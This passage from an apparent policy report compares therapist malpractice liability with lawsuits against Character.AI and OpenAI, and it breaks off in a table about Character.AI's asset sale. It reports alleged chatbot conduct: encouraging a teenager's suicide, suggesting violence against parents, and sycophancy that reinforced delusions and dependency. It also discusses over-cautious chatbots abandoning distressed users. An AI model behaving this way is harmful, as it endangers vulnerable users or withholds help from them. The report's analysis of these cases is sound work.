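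Professional associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that a therapist need only use ordinary professional skill, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. But he would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it.

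A later case from CNA and HPSO's claim report shows why his objection matters. A 50-year-old man going through a divorce had threatened his wife in front of co-workers, and his employer sent him to a counsellor. Over two sessions he said he had weapons at home and had thought about hurting his wife, but denied any current intention to do so. The counsellor cleared him to return to work. The following week he shot his wife and himself. Experts said the counsellor should have warned the wife and made a safety plan that kept the man away from weapons. CNA contributed more than $950,000 to a settlement.

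The counsellor had far less information than Moore did. But a court can expect a thorough risk assessment without expecting the prediction to be right, and the defence could not show that the counsellor had documented an assessment of that kind.

### Confidentiality and differences between states

The therapists in *Tarasoff* also argued that patients would not speak openly if a therapist might repeat what they said. The Supreme Court of California accepted that confidentiality was important but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It added that a therapist should disclose only what is necessary to prevent the danger, and do so discreetly.

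Therapists then lobbied for statutes to clarify the duty. By about 2006, 37 states had one, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*. Some statutes apply only when the danger is imminent, while others apply when it is serious. Many require an identifiable victim. Some require a therapist to act, while others only permit it. In *The Tarasoff Rule*, Johnson, Persad and Sisti found six states with no guidance from statutes or courts: Arkansas, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Mexico and North Dakota.

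*Brady v. Hopper* was a lawsuit that followed John Hinckley's attempt to assassinate President Ronald Reagan in 1981. A federal court in Colorado ruled that a therapist had no duty to third persons when the patient had made no specific threats against identifiable victims, according to *The Duty to Warn and the Liability of Mental Health Care Providers*. New York, by contrast, began requiring mental health professionals in January 2013 to report patients they believe may be dangerous to themselves or others, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Professionals who decide in good faith not to report are protected from liability.

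Therapists can also be held liable for giving a warning, as one psychiatrist was for breaching confidentiality after he or she gave a *Tarasoff* warning. Laws that permit disclosure without requiring it can remove that risk while leaving the decision to the therapist. Widgery reports in *Warning of potential violence* that providers fear mandatory warnings discourage violent people from seeking treatment and make therapists reluctant to accept them as patients. OpenAI faces a similar choice when it decides whether to call the police, although courts have not settled whether a chatbot operator has a comparable duty.

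### How often clients sue, and for what

Patients rarely sue psychiatrists. *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that in the American Medical Association's surveys for 2022 and 2024, 0.5% of psychiatrists had faced a claim in the previous year, compared with 1.8% of all physicians. In the same surveys, 9.2% of psychiatrists and 29.7% of all physicians had ever faced a claim. The yearly figure for psychiatrists is unreliable because it represents about two people out of 413. The career figure is more reliable, and even among psychiatrists aged 55 and over, only 12.4% had ever faced a claim.

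Older data give a higher rate. Jena, Seabury and colleagues found in *Malpractice risk according to physician specialty* (2011) that 2.6% of psychiatrists covered by one large insurer faced a claim each year between 1991 and 2005. The two sources aren't directly comparable, but paid claims against US physicians did fall, from 20.1 per 1,000 physicians a year in 1992–1996 to 8.9 in 2009–2014 (Schaffer, Jena and colleagues, *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims Among US Physicians by Specialty*, 2017).

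Most malpractice claims fail. In industry data cited by Hardiman, 65% of claims against physicians that closed between 2016 and 2018 were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. Only 6% reached a verdict, and physicians won 89% of those.

Psychiatrists prescribe drugs and often work in hospitals, so their figures are only a rough guide to talk therapy. There is much less information about psychologists. The law firm RMFW Law cites 916 malpractice reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank between 1990 and 2004, or about 60 a year nationwide.

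CNA and HPSO describe claims against counsellors that closed between 2018 and 2023 with a payment to the person who sued. They do not give the number of counsellors insured, so nobody can calculate a claim rate from the report. The table shows the most common allegations.

| Allegation | Share of paid claims | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual or romantic relationship | 38.2% | $111,592 |
| Ethical duties in supervision and training | 10.9% | $131,364 |
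| Other non-professional relationship | 6.3% | $88,252 |
| Failure to diagnose properly, including suicide risk | 6.3% | $456,536 |
| Inaccurate reports to courts or other third parties | 6.3% | $171,451 |

Boundary violations account for at least 44.5% of paid claims, a much larger share than in the licensing boards' records. Claims over a client's suicide were 7.0% of the total but cost $387,436 on average. The average for all paid claims rose from $113,642 in the previous report to $157,492. The report's percentages imply only about 128 paid claims, so a few very expensive ones could explain much of the increase.

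### Whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care

In theory, malpractice law gives clinicians a reason to be careful by making negligence expensive. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that tested this theory, 28 of them confined to hospital care. The studies compared the risk of being sued with patient outcomes, using measures of risk such as insurance premiums, past claims, and state laws that limit damages.

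| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Limited or partial evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

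In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) found the review's answer convincing but pointed out weaknesses in the studies. Twenty-one of the 37 studies measured liability by the number or cost of claims or by the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, which could hide any improvement produced by fear of lawsuits. Doctors also tend to know little about their state's malpractice law, so they may not notice when it changes. Hardly any of the studies included a comparison group with no liability, so they mostly show whether somewhat more liability is better than somewhat less, not what would happen if nobody could sue.

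Studies of damages caps avoid some of these problems. A cap limits what a jury can award for noneconomic losses such as pain and distress, so adopting one suddenly makes lawsuits less threatening to every doctor in the state. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable adverse events after states adopted caps. According to Public Citizen's and Jotwell's summaries of an earlier draft, the study compared changes in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with changes in other states over the same period. That design rules out nationwide trends as an explanation, but not other changes in those five states.

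Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no such decline after caps. They did find some evidence that treatment improved when states changed the law to hold physicians to a higher clinical standard. The two studies conflict on whether the size of awards matters. If Frakes and Jena are right, telling clinicians clearly what the law requires may do more good than increasing the awards they face.

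All of this evidence concerns physicians and outcomes such as deaths and birth injuries, which have little to do with dependency or exploitation. Many hospital errors come from how the hospital works, so the threat of a lawsuit against one doctor may not prevent them. That threat could be more effective for a therapist in private practice, who controls nearly everything that happens in a session, but therapists are less likely than physicians to be sued.

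The effect of liability probably also depends on the type of violation. Sage and Underhill argue that liability improves behaviour only if clinicians believe that good care keeps them out of court. Every therapist knows that sex with a client is forbidden and can be sure of avoiding that lawsuit. But nobody can tell in advance which clients who mention suicide will attempt it, so a therapist who does everything right may still end up in court.

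### Delay, defensive practice and unpaid injuries

Most people injured by medical negligence never sue, and only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*. Some claims without merit are also paid. Therapy clients have extra reasons not to sue, since a lawsuit may expose their treatment records and force them to testify about a relationship they are ashamed of. Paid claims against counsellors closed an average of 3.5 years after the incident, and the slowest took more than 12 years.

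Caps are especially hard on therapy clients because their main injury is often emotional distress, as it was in 44.5% of the paid claims against counsellors. California's cap was $250,000 for decades. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) calculated that it would have reached $1.257 million by the end of 2021 if it had kept up with inflation.

Fear of lawsuits also changes how clinicians treat people who have no intention of suing. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 physicians with recent claims, in which 36.2% said they now ordered more tests and 21.6% said they avoided certain patients. Therapists have few tests to order, so defensive practice is more likely to mean hospitalizing suicidal clients too readily or refusing to treat them.

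Weaker malpractice laws might not reduce defensive practice much. *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of physicians practised defensively in the five states with the highest malpractice risk and 64% in the five with the lowest. *Predictors of Defensive Practices among Italian Psychiatrists*, a survey, found that those who practised defensively were no more likely than others to have had a complaint made against them. The researchers suggest that the stress of treating suicidal or violent patients may matter more.

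### What lawsuits achieve

A lawsuit can give an injured client money for further treatment and lost earnings, which neither a supervisor nor a revoked licence provides. In Norway, patients and families can instead apply for compensation to a public body, which decides whether treatment failed and whether the failure caused the injury. It approved 49% of 356 claims over suicides and suicide attempts from 2009 to 2019, according to *Characteristics of Patients Who Complete Suicide and Suicide Attempts While Undergoing Treatment*. That rate is high by American standards, although the claims may not be comparable.

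American lawsuits are better at forcing people to hand over evidence. The student's counsellor would probably not have volunteered his phone records without one. Courts also define duties that no legislature has written down. *Tarasoff* began as one family's claim, but it changed what therapists across the country had to consider when a patient threatened someone.

The people who employ or supervise a careless therapist can also be sued. In another claim from CNA and HPSO's report, an intern accepted large donations from a client for a programme owned by the intern's supervisor, who also owned the practice. The supervisor had signed the intern's notes without ever discussing the client's progress face to face, and learned of the donations only when the client demanded the money back. Resolving the claim cost more than $600,000. Mello and colleagues favour a broader version of this approach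 for hospitals, making the institution rather than the individual doctor primarily responsible for malpractice. Sage and Underhill agree that this is more likely to improve care, because an institution can change how all its staff work.

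## Lawsuits against chatbot companies

A chatbot operator has even more control over its product than a hospital has over its staff, so a successful lawsuit could change how the chatbot treats every user. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Many more people have sued since, but as of early December 2026 no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

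### What Garcia alleged

Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations, which never went before a jury.

Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist", but spent most of his time with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of those conversations became sexual. One character, based on Daenerys Targaryen, told him it loved him and asked him to ignore other women. Sewell quit his school basketball team, spent more time alone in his bedroom, and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a single day without the character.

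His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he came home right now. The character urged him to come home, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Most of the alleged harm in this account came from a companion chatbot rather than the "therapist". The companion never claimed a licence, so a law against false credentials would not have prevented that harm. A human therapist who behaved like the companion would have lost their licence and probably gone to prison.

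Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked on an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claims. Conway let nearly all of the claims go ahead.

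Product liability makes a seller responsible for injuries caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design and not from the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product. Garcia similarly complained that Character.AI was designed without a way to confirm users' ages, report problems or exclude indecent content, and that its characters were given human mannerisms such as stuttering.

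Lawyers disagree about how much the order settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* calls the question open. The order supports a narrower reading than either, in which only the design features, not the conversation itself, count as a product.

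The company also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' messages. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a website uses a language model to determine which posts to remove.

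*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, presents the ruling as a decision that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech. That overstates the ruling, because Judge Conway left the question for later.

The judge dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

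### A settlement without a verdict

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). In one case brought by a family, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

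The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement was still pending in late February, when a Florida law firm was claiming a share of it as fees (Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Once a settlement is complete, a court normally dismisses the case "with prejudice", which stops the plaintiff from suing again over the same claims but does not decide who was right.

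Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death, and Conway never returned to the question of speech. No appeals court reviewed her order, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The public also lost its best chance to learn what the company's staff knew. A licensing board may at least learn of a psychologist's malpractice settlement, but chatbot companies have no licensing board.

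Garcia still had good reasons to settle. A trial would have made her son's most private messages public, and she might have lost.

### Why families plead product liability

A malpractice claim requires a professional who has taken on a client. Chatbot users don't sign a consent form for treatment, and the operator usually denies offering treatment. Product liability claims don't require a professional relationship. Under strict liability, a family must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Focusing on the product's design also helps plaintiffs answer the argument that they are trying to punish speech.

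Plaintiffs who sue chatbot companies cannot rely on a professional standard of care, because no profession has agreed on how a companion chatbot should behave after six months of nightly conversations. A clinician could still testify against the operator, but the operator would reply that it never promised therapy.

Plaintiffs also cannot rely on the duty a therapist owes a patient. Garcia argued that Character Technologies had a special relationship with her son. Conway found no authority for this, because the Florida cases involved defendants with physical custody of someone, such as hospitals. She instead found a duty under the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control that risk.

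That duty is broader in one respect than the duty to protect in *Tarasoff*, because the injured person need not be someone a client has threatened. But it gives operators much less guidance. An operator told to take reasonable precautions has to guess whether referring the user to a crisis line is enough, or whether it must also end the conversation or alert a parent.

It is very hard to base a product liability case on dependency alone. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025, holding that the state's law requires a physical injury. If the divorced man lived in New York and his only injury was that he now talked to a chatbot instead of his sister, he would probably lose for the same reason.

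### Design, warnings and negligence

The main claims ask different questions, so operators have different answers to each.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | The operator's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product's design was defective and caused the injury | A chatbot is a service, and its replies are speech |
| Failure to warn | An adequate warning would have prevented the injury | Nobody would have read it or acted on it |
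| Negligence | The operator had a duty of care and carelessly caused the injury | Nobody owes a general duty to prevent another person's suicide |
| Negligence per se | The operator broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm | The law doesn't cover what the chatbot did |

The design claims against OpenAI focus on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users. Plaintiffs say this reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, also argue in their complaint that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

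This argument is strong because it suggests a safer design already existed. But blocking a suicidal user is different from blocking a request for song lyrics. The psychologists at Brown who reviewed a chatbot's replies regarded an abrupt refusal to help a depressed client as abandonment, so an operator could argue the proposed safeguard would have made things worse.

In her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia wrote that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that nothing showed she usually read warnings or monitored his devices. Conway replied that a plaintiff need not plead a history of heeding warnings. The objection could have been more effective at trial, because Character.AI displays disclaimers, and under Florida law a person who ignored one warning can't blame an injury on the lack of another.

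In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a mother who didn't use the app would have seen a warning in it. But she might have seen the age rating, which listed Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024.

### Using criminal and licensing laws in private suits

Negligence per se lets plaintiffs take the standard of care from a statute. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child. Conway allowed the claim mostly because neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could break that law.

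In California, four of the first eight suits against OpenAI rely on the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One also relies on the manslaughter statute. It will be difficult for these plaintiffs to prove that the aid or encouragement was deliberate, because OpenAI's staff almost certainly did not know about the conversations as they happened, and courts have no settled way to attribute an intention to a model.

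Licensing law could also supply a standard. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, say that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). The Raines sued for defective design, failure to warn and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. That law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so private plaintiffs can use it to sue over licensing violations. Under it, courts can order a company to stop the practice or return money, but they cannot award damages for a death.

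A missing licence can also be hard to connect to an injury. Garcia accused Character Technologies of deceiving users with characters that claimed to be mental health professionals, but Conway noted that she never specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed. The deception claim survived because he allegedly believed that the characters were real. Pennsylvania doesn't face this difficulty in its suit over Emilie.

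### Free speech and Section 230

Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, whoever wrote them. He also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with a chatbot's design without discussing what it writes. He points to an Illinois case in which the court, partly on First Amendment grounds, rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. FIRE, a free-speech group, notes on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media.

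This defence is strongest when the plaintiff complains that a character expressed a harmful idea, and weaker when the complaint is that the operator never checked a child's age or alerted anyone after repeated mentions of suicide. Goldman argued that the government can't constitutionally require age checks online, but in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. Sycophancy falls between these cases because it results from training, which looks like design, but users experience it entirely through words.

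Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In social media cases, judges have used it to block claims about other people's posts while allowing some claims about a platform's own design or warnings. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230. National Law Review says the defence is very unlikely to protect AI companies because the replies come from their own models, not from an outside author. Character.AI would have a slightly better argument than OpenAI because users write descriptions of its characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

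### User misuse and the causes of suicide

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument applies much better to a user who collects ordinary facts for a crime than to a lonely teenager whom a chatbot encourages to die.

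An operator can also cite terms of service that forbid dangerous uses or limit its liability. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia disaffirmed any that her son had made with Character Technologies. Adults generally can't, so the terms may be a bigger obstacle to their lawsuits.

Causation is likely to be the hardest issue at trial. A family must show that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had been safer. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder and had just lost his phone, and a defence lawyer would have asked the jury to consider both. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, has tried to answer this argument in advance by saying that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). His father told KQED's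 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. One of those words appears on the back of a painting Mathias made before he died.

A transcript can show exactly what a chatbot wrote and when, and few malpractice plaintiffs have evidence that detailed. But it doesn't establish what the user would have done without the chatbot.

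The Nelson family's complaint cites a California law that stops AI companies from defending themselves by claiming that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, according to the broadcaster CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). Plaintiffs still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

### The cases against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. By mid-November, enough similar cases had been filed that lawyers asked California's courts to coordinate them, which puts related suits before one judge. Five of the eight cases in the request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, recommended San Francisco as the venue for 12 cases, and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

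Four more people or families, including the Habibs, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 14, 2026. Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law expects these suits to join the coordinated cases. As of early December, no trial date or ruling on OpenAI's liability was public.

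The closest parallel to *Tarasoff* is the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one.

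Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm someone else was a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm himself. The ruling let both suits continue without deciding either question. If the mother's estate wins, operators could become responsible for harm to people who never used their chatbots.

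### State attorneys general

A state can sue a chatbot company whether or not families have sued or settled. On January 8, 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement became public, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies and its founders for unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. The state accuses the company of marketing Character.AI as harmless entertainment.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own courts. Those eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly for children. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent, and Iowa separately makes a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

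These state suits address the boundary norms more directly than most of the families' suits do. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Consumer protection law usually lets a state seek penalties without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove.

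Deception claims are also limited because a company can often comply by changing its advertising. If OpenAI warned every user that ChatGPT can become addictive, the states would find it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger, but the divorced man could become just as dependent. The states would also need to win a claim of unfair design to change the conversations he has.

### The social media verdict and Meta's settlement

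Social media companies have already gone to trial over similar accusations. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial* (2026). Thousands of people have brought similar suits, so this trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what the other suits might be worth.

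The Los Angeles test cases produced no second verdict that year. One plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped her claims against Meta. Two others settled with Meta in October and with Snap on November 2, ending their trial during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The Straits Times' *Meta settles, leaving Snap sole defendant in new social media trial* notes that settling limits a company's costs and spares its executives from testifying.

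The states obtained far more money from Meta, which settled consumer protection claims over the safety of young users on August 26, in the second week of a federal trial in California (Morgan, 2026, *Meta Deal Highlights Advisory Jury Issues, Litigation Risk*). Geo News reports that Meta's settlements with nearly every state and territory total up to $18 billion. A judge approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 of the states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

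The $18 billion settlement equals 3,000 awards the size of the Los Angeles jury's. One such award is a minor expense for companies of this size, but thousands of suits are pending. OpenAI faces only dozens of private suits, so for now it probably has more to fear from the states than from the families.

The comparison with social media lawsuits has limits. Social media plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which a jury can consider separately from the videos on the screen. Chatbot plaintiffs mostly blame features of the chatbot's replies, so the free-speech defence may work better against them. But social media companies can say that other people made the harmful posts, while OpenAI can't say that about ChatGPT's replies.

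### Safeguards that followed the lawsuits

Both companies added protections as the suits accumulated.

| Date | Safeguard | Nearby legal events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI's age rating of 12 and over ends | Garcia sues two months later |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces safety features for teenagers | Two lawsuits over underage users |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI describes safeguards it plans to improve | The Raines sue the same day |
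| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI lets parents link accounts and receive alerts | The Raine suit, then the FTC's orders in September |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Conway's order in May and the FTC's orders in September |
| May 2026 | OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact for adults | Coordination of 12 cases in February |
| August 2026 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June |

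The order of events suggests that lawsuits had some influence but can't establish it. Character.AI's age rating changed before Garcia sued, so her complaint did not cause the change, although the company may have expected trouble. OpenAI published its plans for safeguards in August 2025, on the same day the complaint against it was filed, so it could hardly have drawn them up in response. It may have published them sooner because of the suit, or because journalists were already asking questions.

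Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the strongest candidate for a change caused by the lawsuits. The ban was expensive for a company that depended on young users, and Character.AI announced it about a year after Garcia sued and five months after failing to get her case dismissed. But the FTC had demanded answers about companion chatbots only weeks earlier, and Garcia had just testified before the Senate, describing in her written testimony chatbots with a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Internal emails might show which pressure mattered most, and a trial could have made them public.

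In a statement quoted by Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, the law firm for the families who settled praised Character Technologies for "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. People who have just settled have reasons to be polite, so the praise is weak evidence that the steps worked.

Lawyers for the families told Nolan that they worried about the ban cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. Therapists try to avoid this problem by preparing clients for the end of treatment. A lawsuit can make a company stop a dangerous practice, but it is poorly suited to ensuring that the company does so carefully.

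Nearly all these changes protect teenagers or people in immediate danger, which is unsurprising because most of the plaintiffs are bereaved families. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are an exception, but none of the safeguards in the table would help an adult who uses a chatbot every night and slowly stops seeing friends.

### Whether lawsuits can replace regulation

Supporters of liability can point out that Garcia didn't need a chatbot law to sue. Conway applied general rules about defective products and foreseeable risks, and judges can apply the same rules to new products. Unlike legislators, who have to predict which features will be dangerous, plaintiffs only have to explain what happened. As in malpractice cases, lawsuits can also compensate families and force defendants to hand over evidence.

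Lawsuits can also be fairly quick. Garcia's case took about 14 months from filing to settlement, while California's Board of Psychology took an average of 32 months to discipline a psychologist.

Critics object that lawsuits come too late, since courts hear a case only after someone has been badly hurt. Lawsuits also leave companies without a clear standard. The claims by attorneys general against OpenAI are now before nine state courts, which may disagree about the same design. A settlement can end a case before a judge explains what the company should have done differently. Research on malpractice also gives little reason to expect the threat of a lawsuit alone to improve care.

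Some critics worry more about too much liability than too little. Goldman calls the *Garcia* order extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He fears that if companies can be sued for every app built on their models, they will stop letting others build on them, which would leave the market to a few very large companies. But the order is narrower than that, because Conway relied on allegations that Google had supplied technology and computing services adapted to Character Technologies' needs. She found that using technology similar to Google's would not have been enough.

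Over-caution is a more immediate danger. Just as some therapists refuse suicidal clients, an operator could make its chatbot end any conversation that mentions despair. That might reduce its legal risk but leave an uninsured person with nobody to talk to at night. A regulator could forbid this practice or set a standard for how chatbots should respond, but a jury deciding a case about a single death can't easily do either.

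The L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that high-profile lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass chatbot safety bills. The companion chatbot laws in California, Washington and Oregon let injured users sue. This gives courts a written standard to apply, and users can enforce the rules without relying on a state budget.

Collecting damages also requires a defendant that can pay them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, before any jury had heard a family's case against it.

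## Who pays and who keeps the records when a chatbot company fails

A client who wins a malpractice case usually collects from an insurer, because few therapists could pay a large award themselves. Most American states don't require therapists to carry malpractice insurance, but clinics and the health plans that pay for therapy often require it. A common policy pays up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million in a year, and many policies also help pay to defend a therapist's licence before a board.

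### How a therapist's insurance works

Clients rarely sue, so liability insurance is cheap, often a few hundred dollars a year for a counsellor. Insurers ask applicants about their licence, the kind of work they do, and any earlier complaints or claims. They can charge someone with a bad record more or refuse to insure them, and they may give a discount for taking a course on avoiding lawsuits. Many policies limit what they pay for sexual misconduct, though sexual or romantic relationships were the most common allegation in the paid claims that CNA and HPSO reported.

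Clients can make claims years after therapy, so the type of insurance policy matters. Suppose a counsellor makes a serious mistake in 2026, retires in 2027, and is sued in 2029. An "occurrence" policy in force in 2026 covers the claim, however late it comes. A "claims-made" policy covers it only if the policy is still in force when the client makes the claim, so a retired counsellor needs an extension called tail cover. If the counsellor has gone bankrupt by then, state law generally still requires the insurer to pay.

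### When a practice closes

The psychologists' code also requires them to make reasonable efforts to keep services going if they fall ill, move, retire or die, and to plan for the transfer and confidentiality of their records. California psychologists must keep an adult's records for at least seven years after treatment ends. Many therapists, though not all, write a "professional will" naming a colleague who will contact clients and take charge of the files. Without one, a therapist's sudden death can leave the files with a relative who doesn't know what to do with them.

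When a therapist sells a practice, federal health privacy law allows patients' records to go with it, but the buyer normally has to be another health care provider bound by the same law. The divorced man's file could pass to a therapist he has never met, who would have the same duty to keep it secret.

### How Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies, which did not have the duties of a health care provider, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, IBTimes UK reported. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

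The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* lists the company's reasons more fully as lawsuits, government investigations, the price of computing power and skilled staff, the loss of its founders to Google, and a business that never became profitable. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The families' settlements are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to the failure. But with losses that large, the company would probably have failed eventually even if nobody had sued.

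### Disney and Smirks and Pangs

The company divided its business between two buyers.

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC |
|---|---|---|
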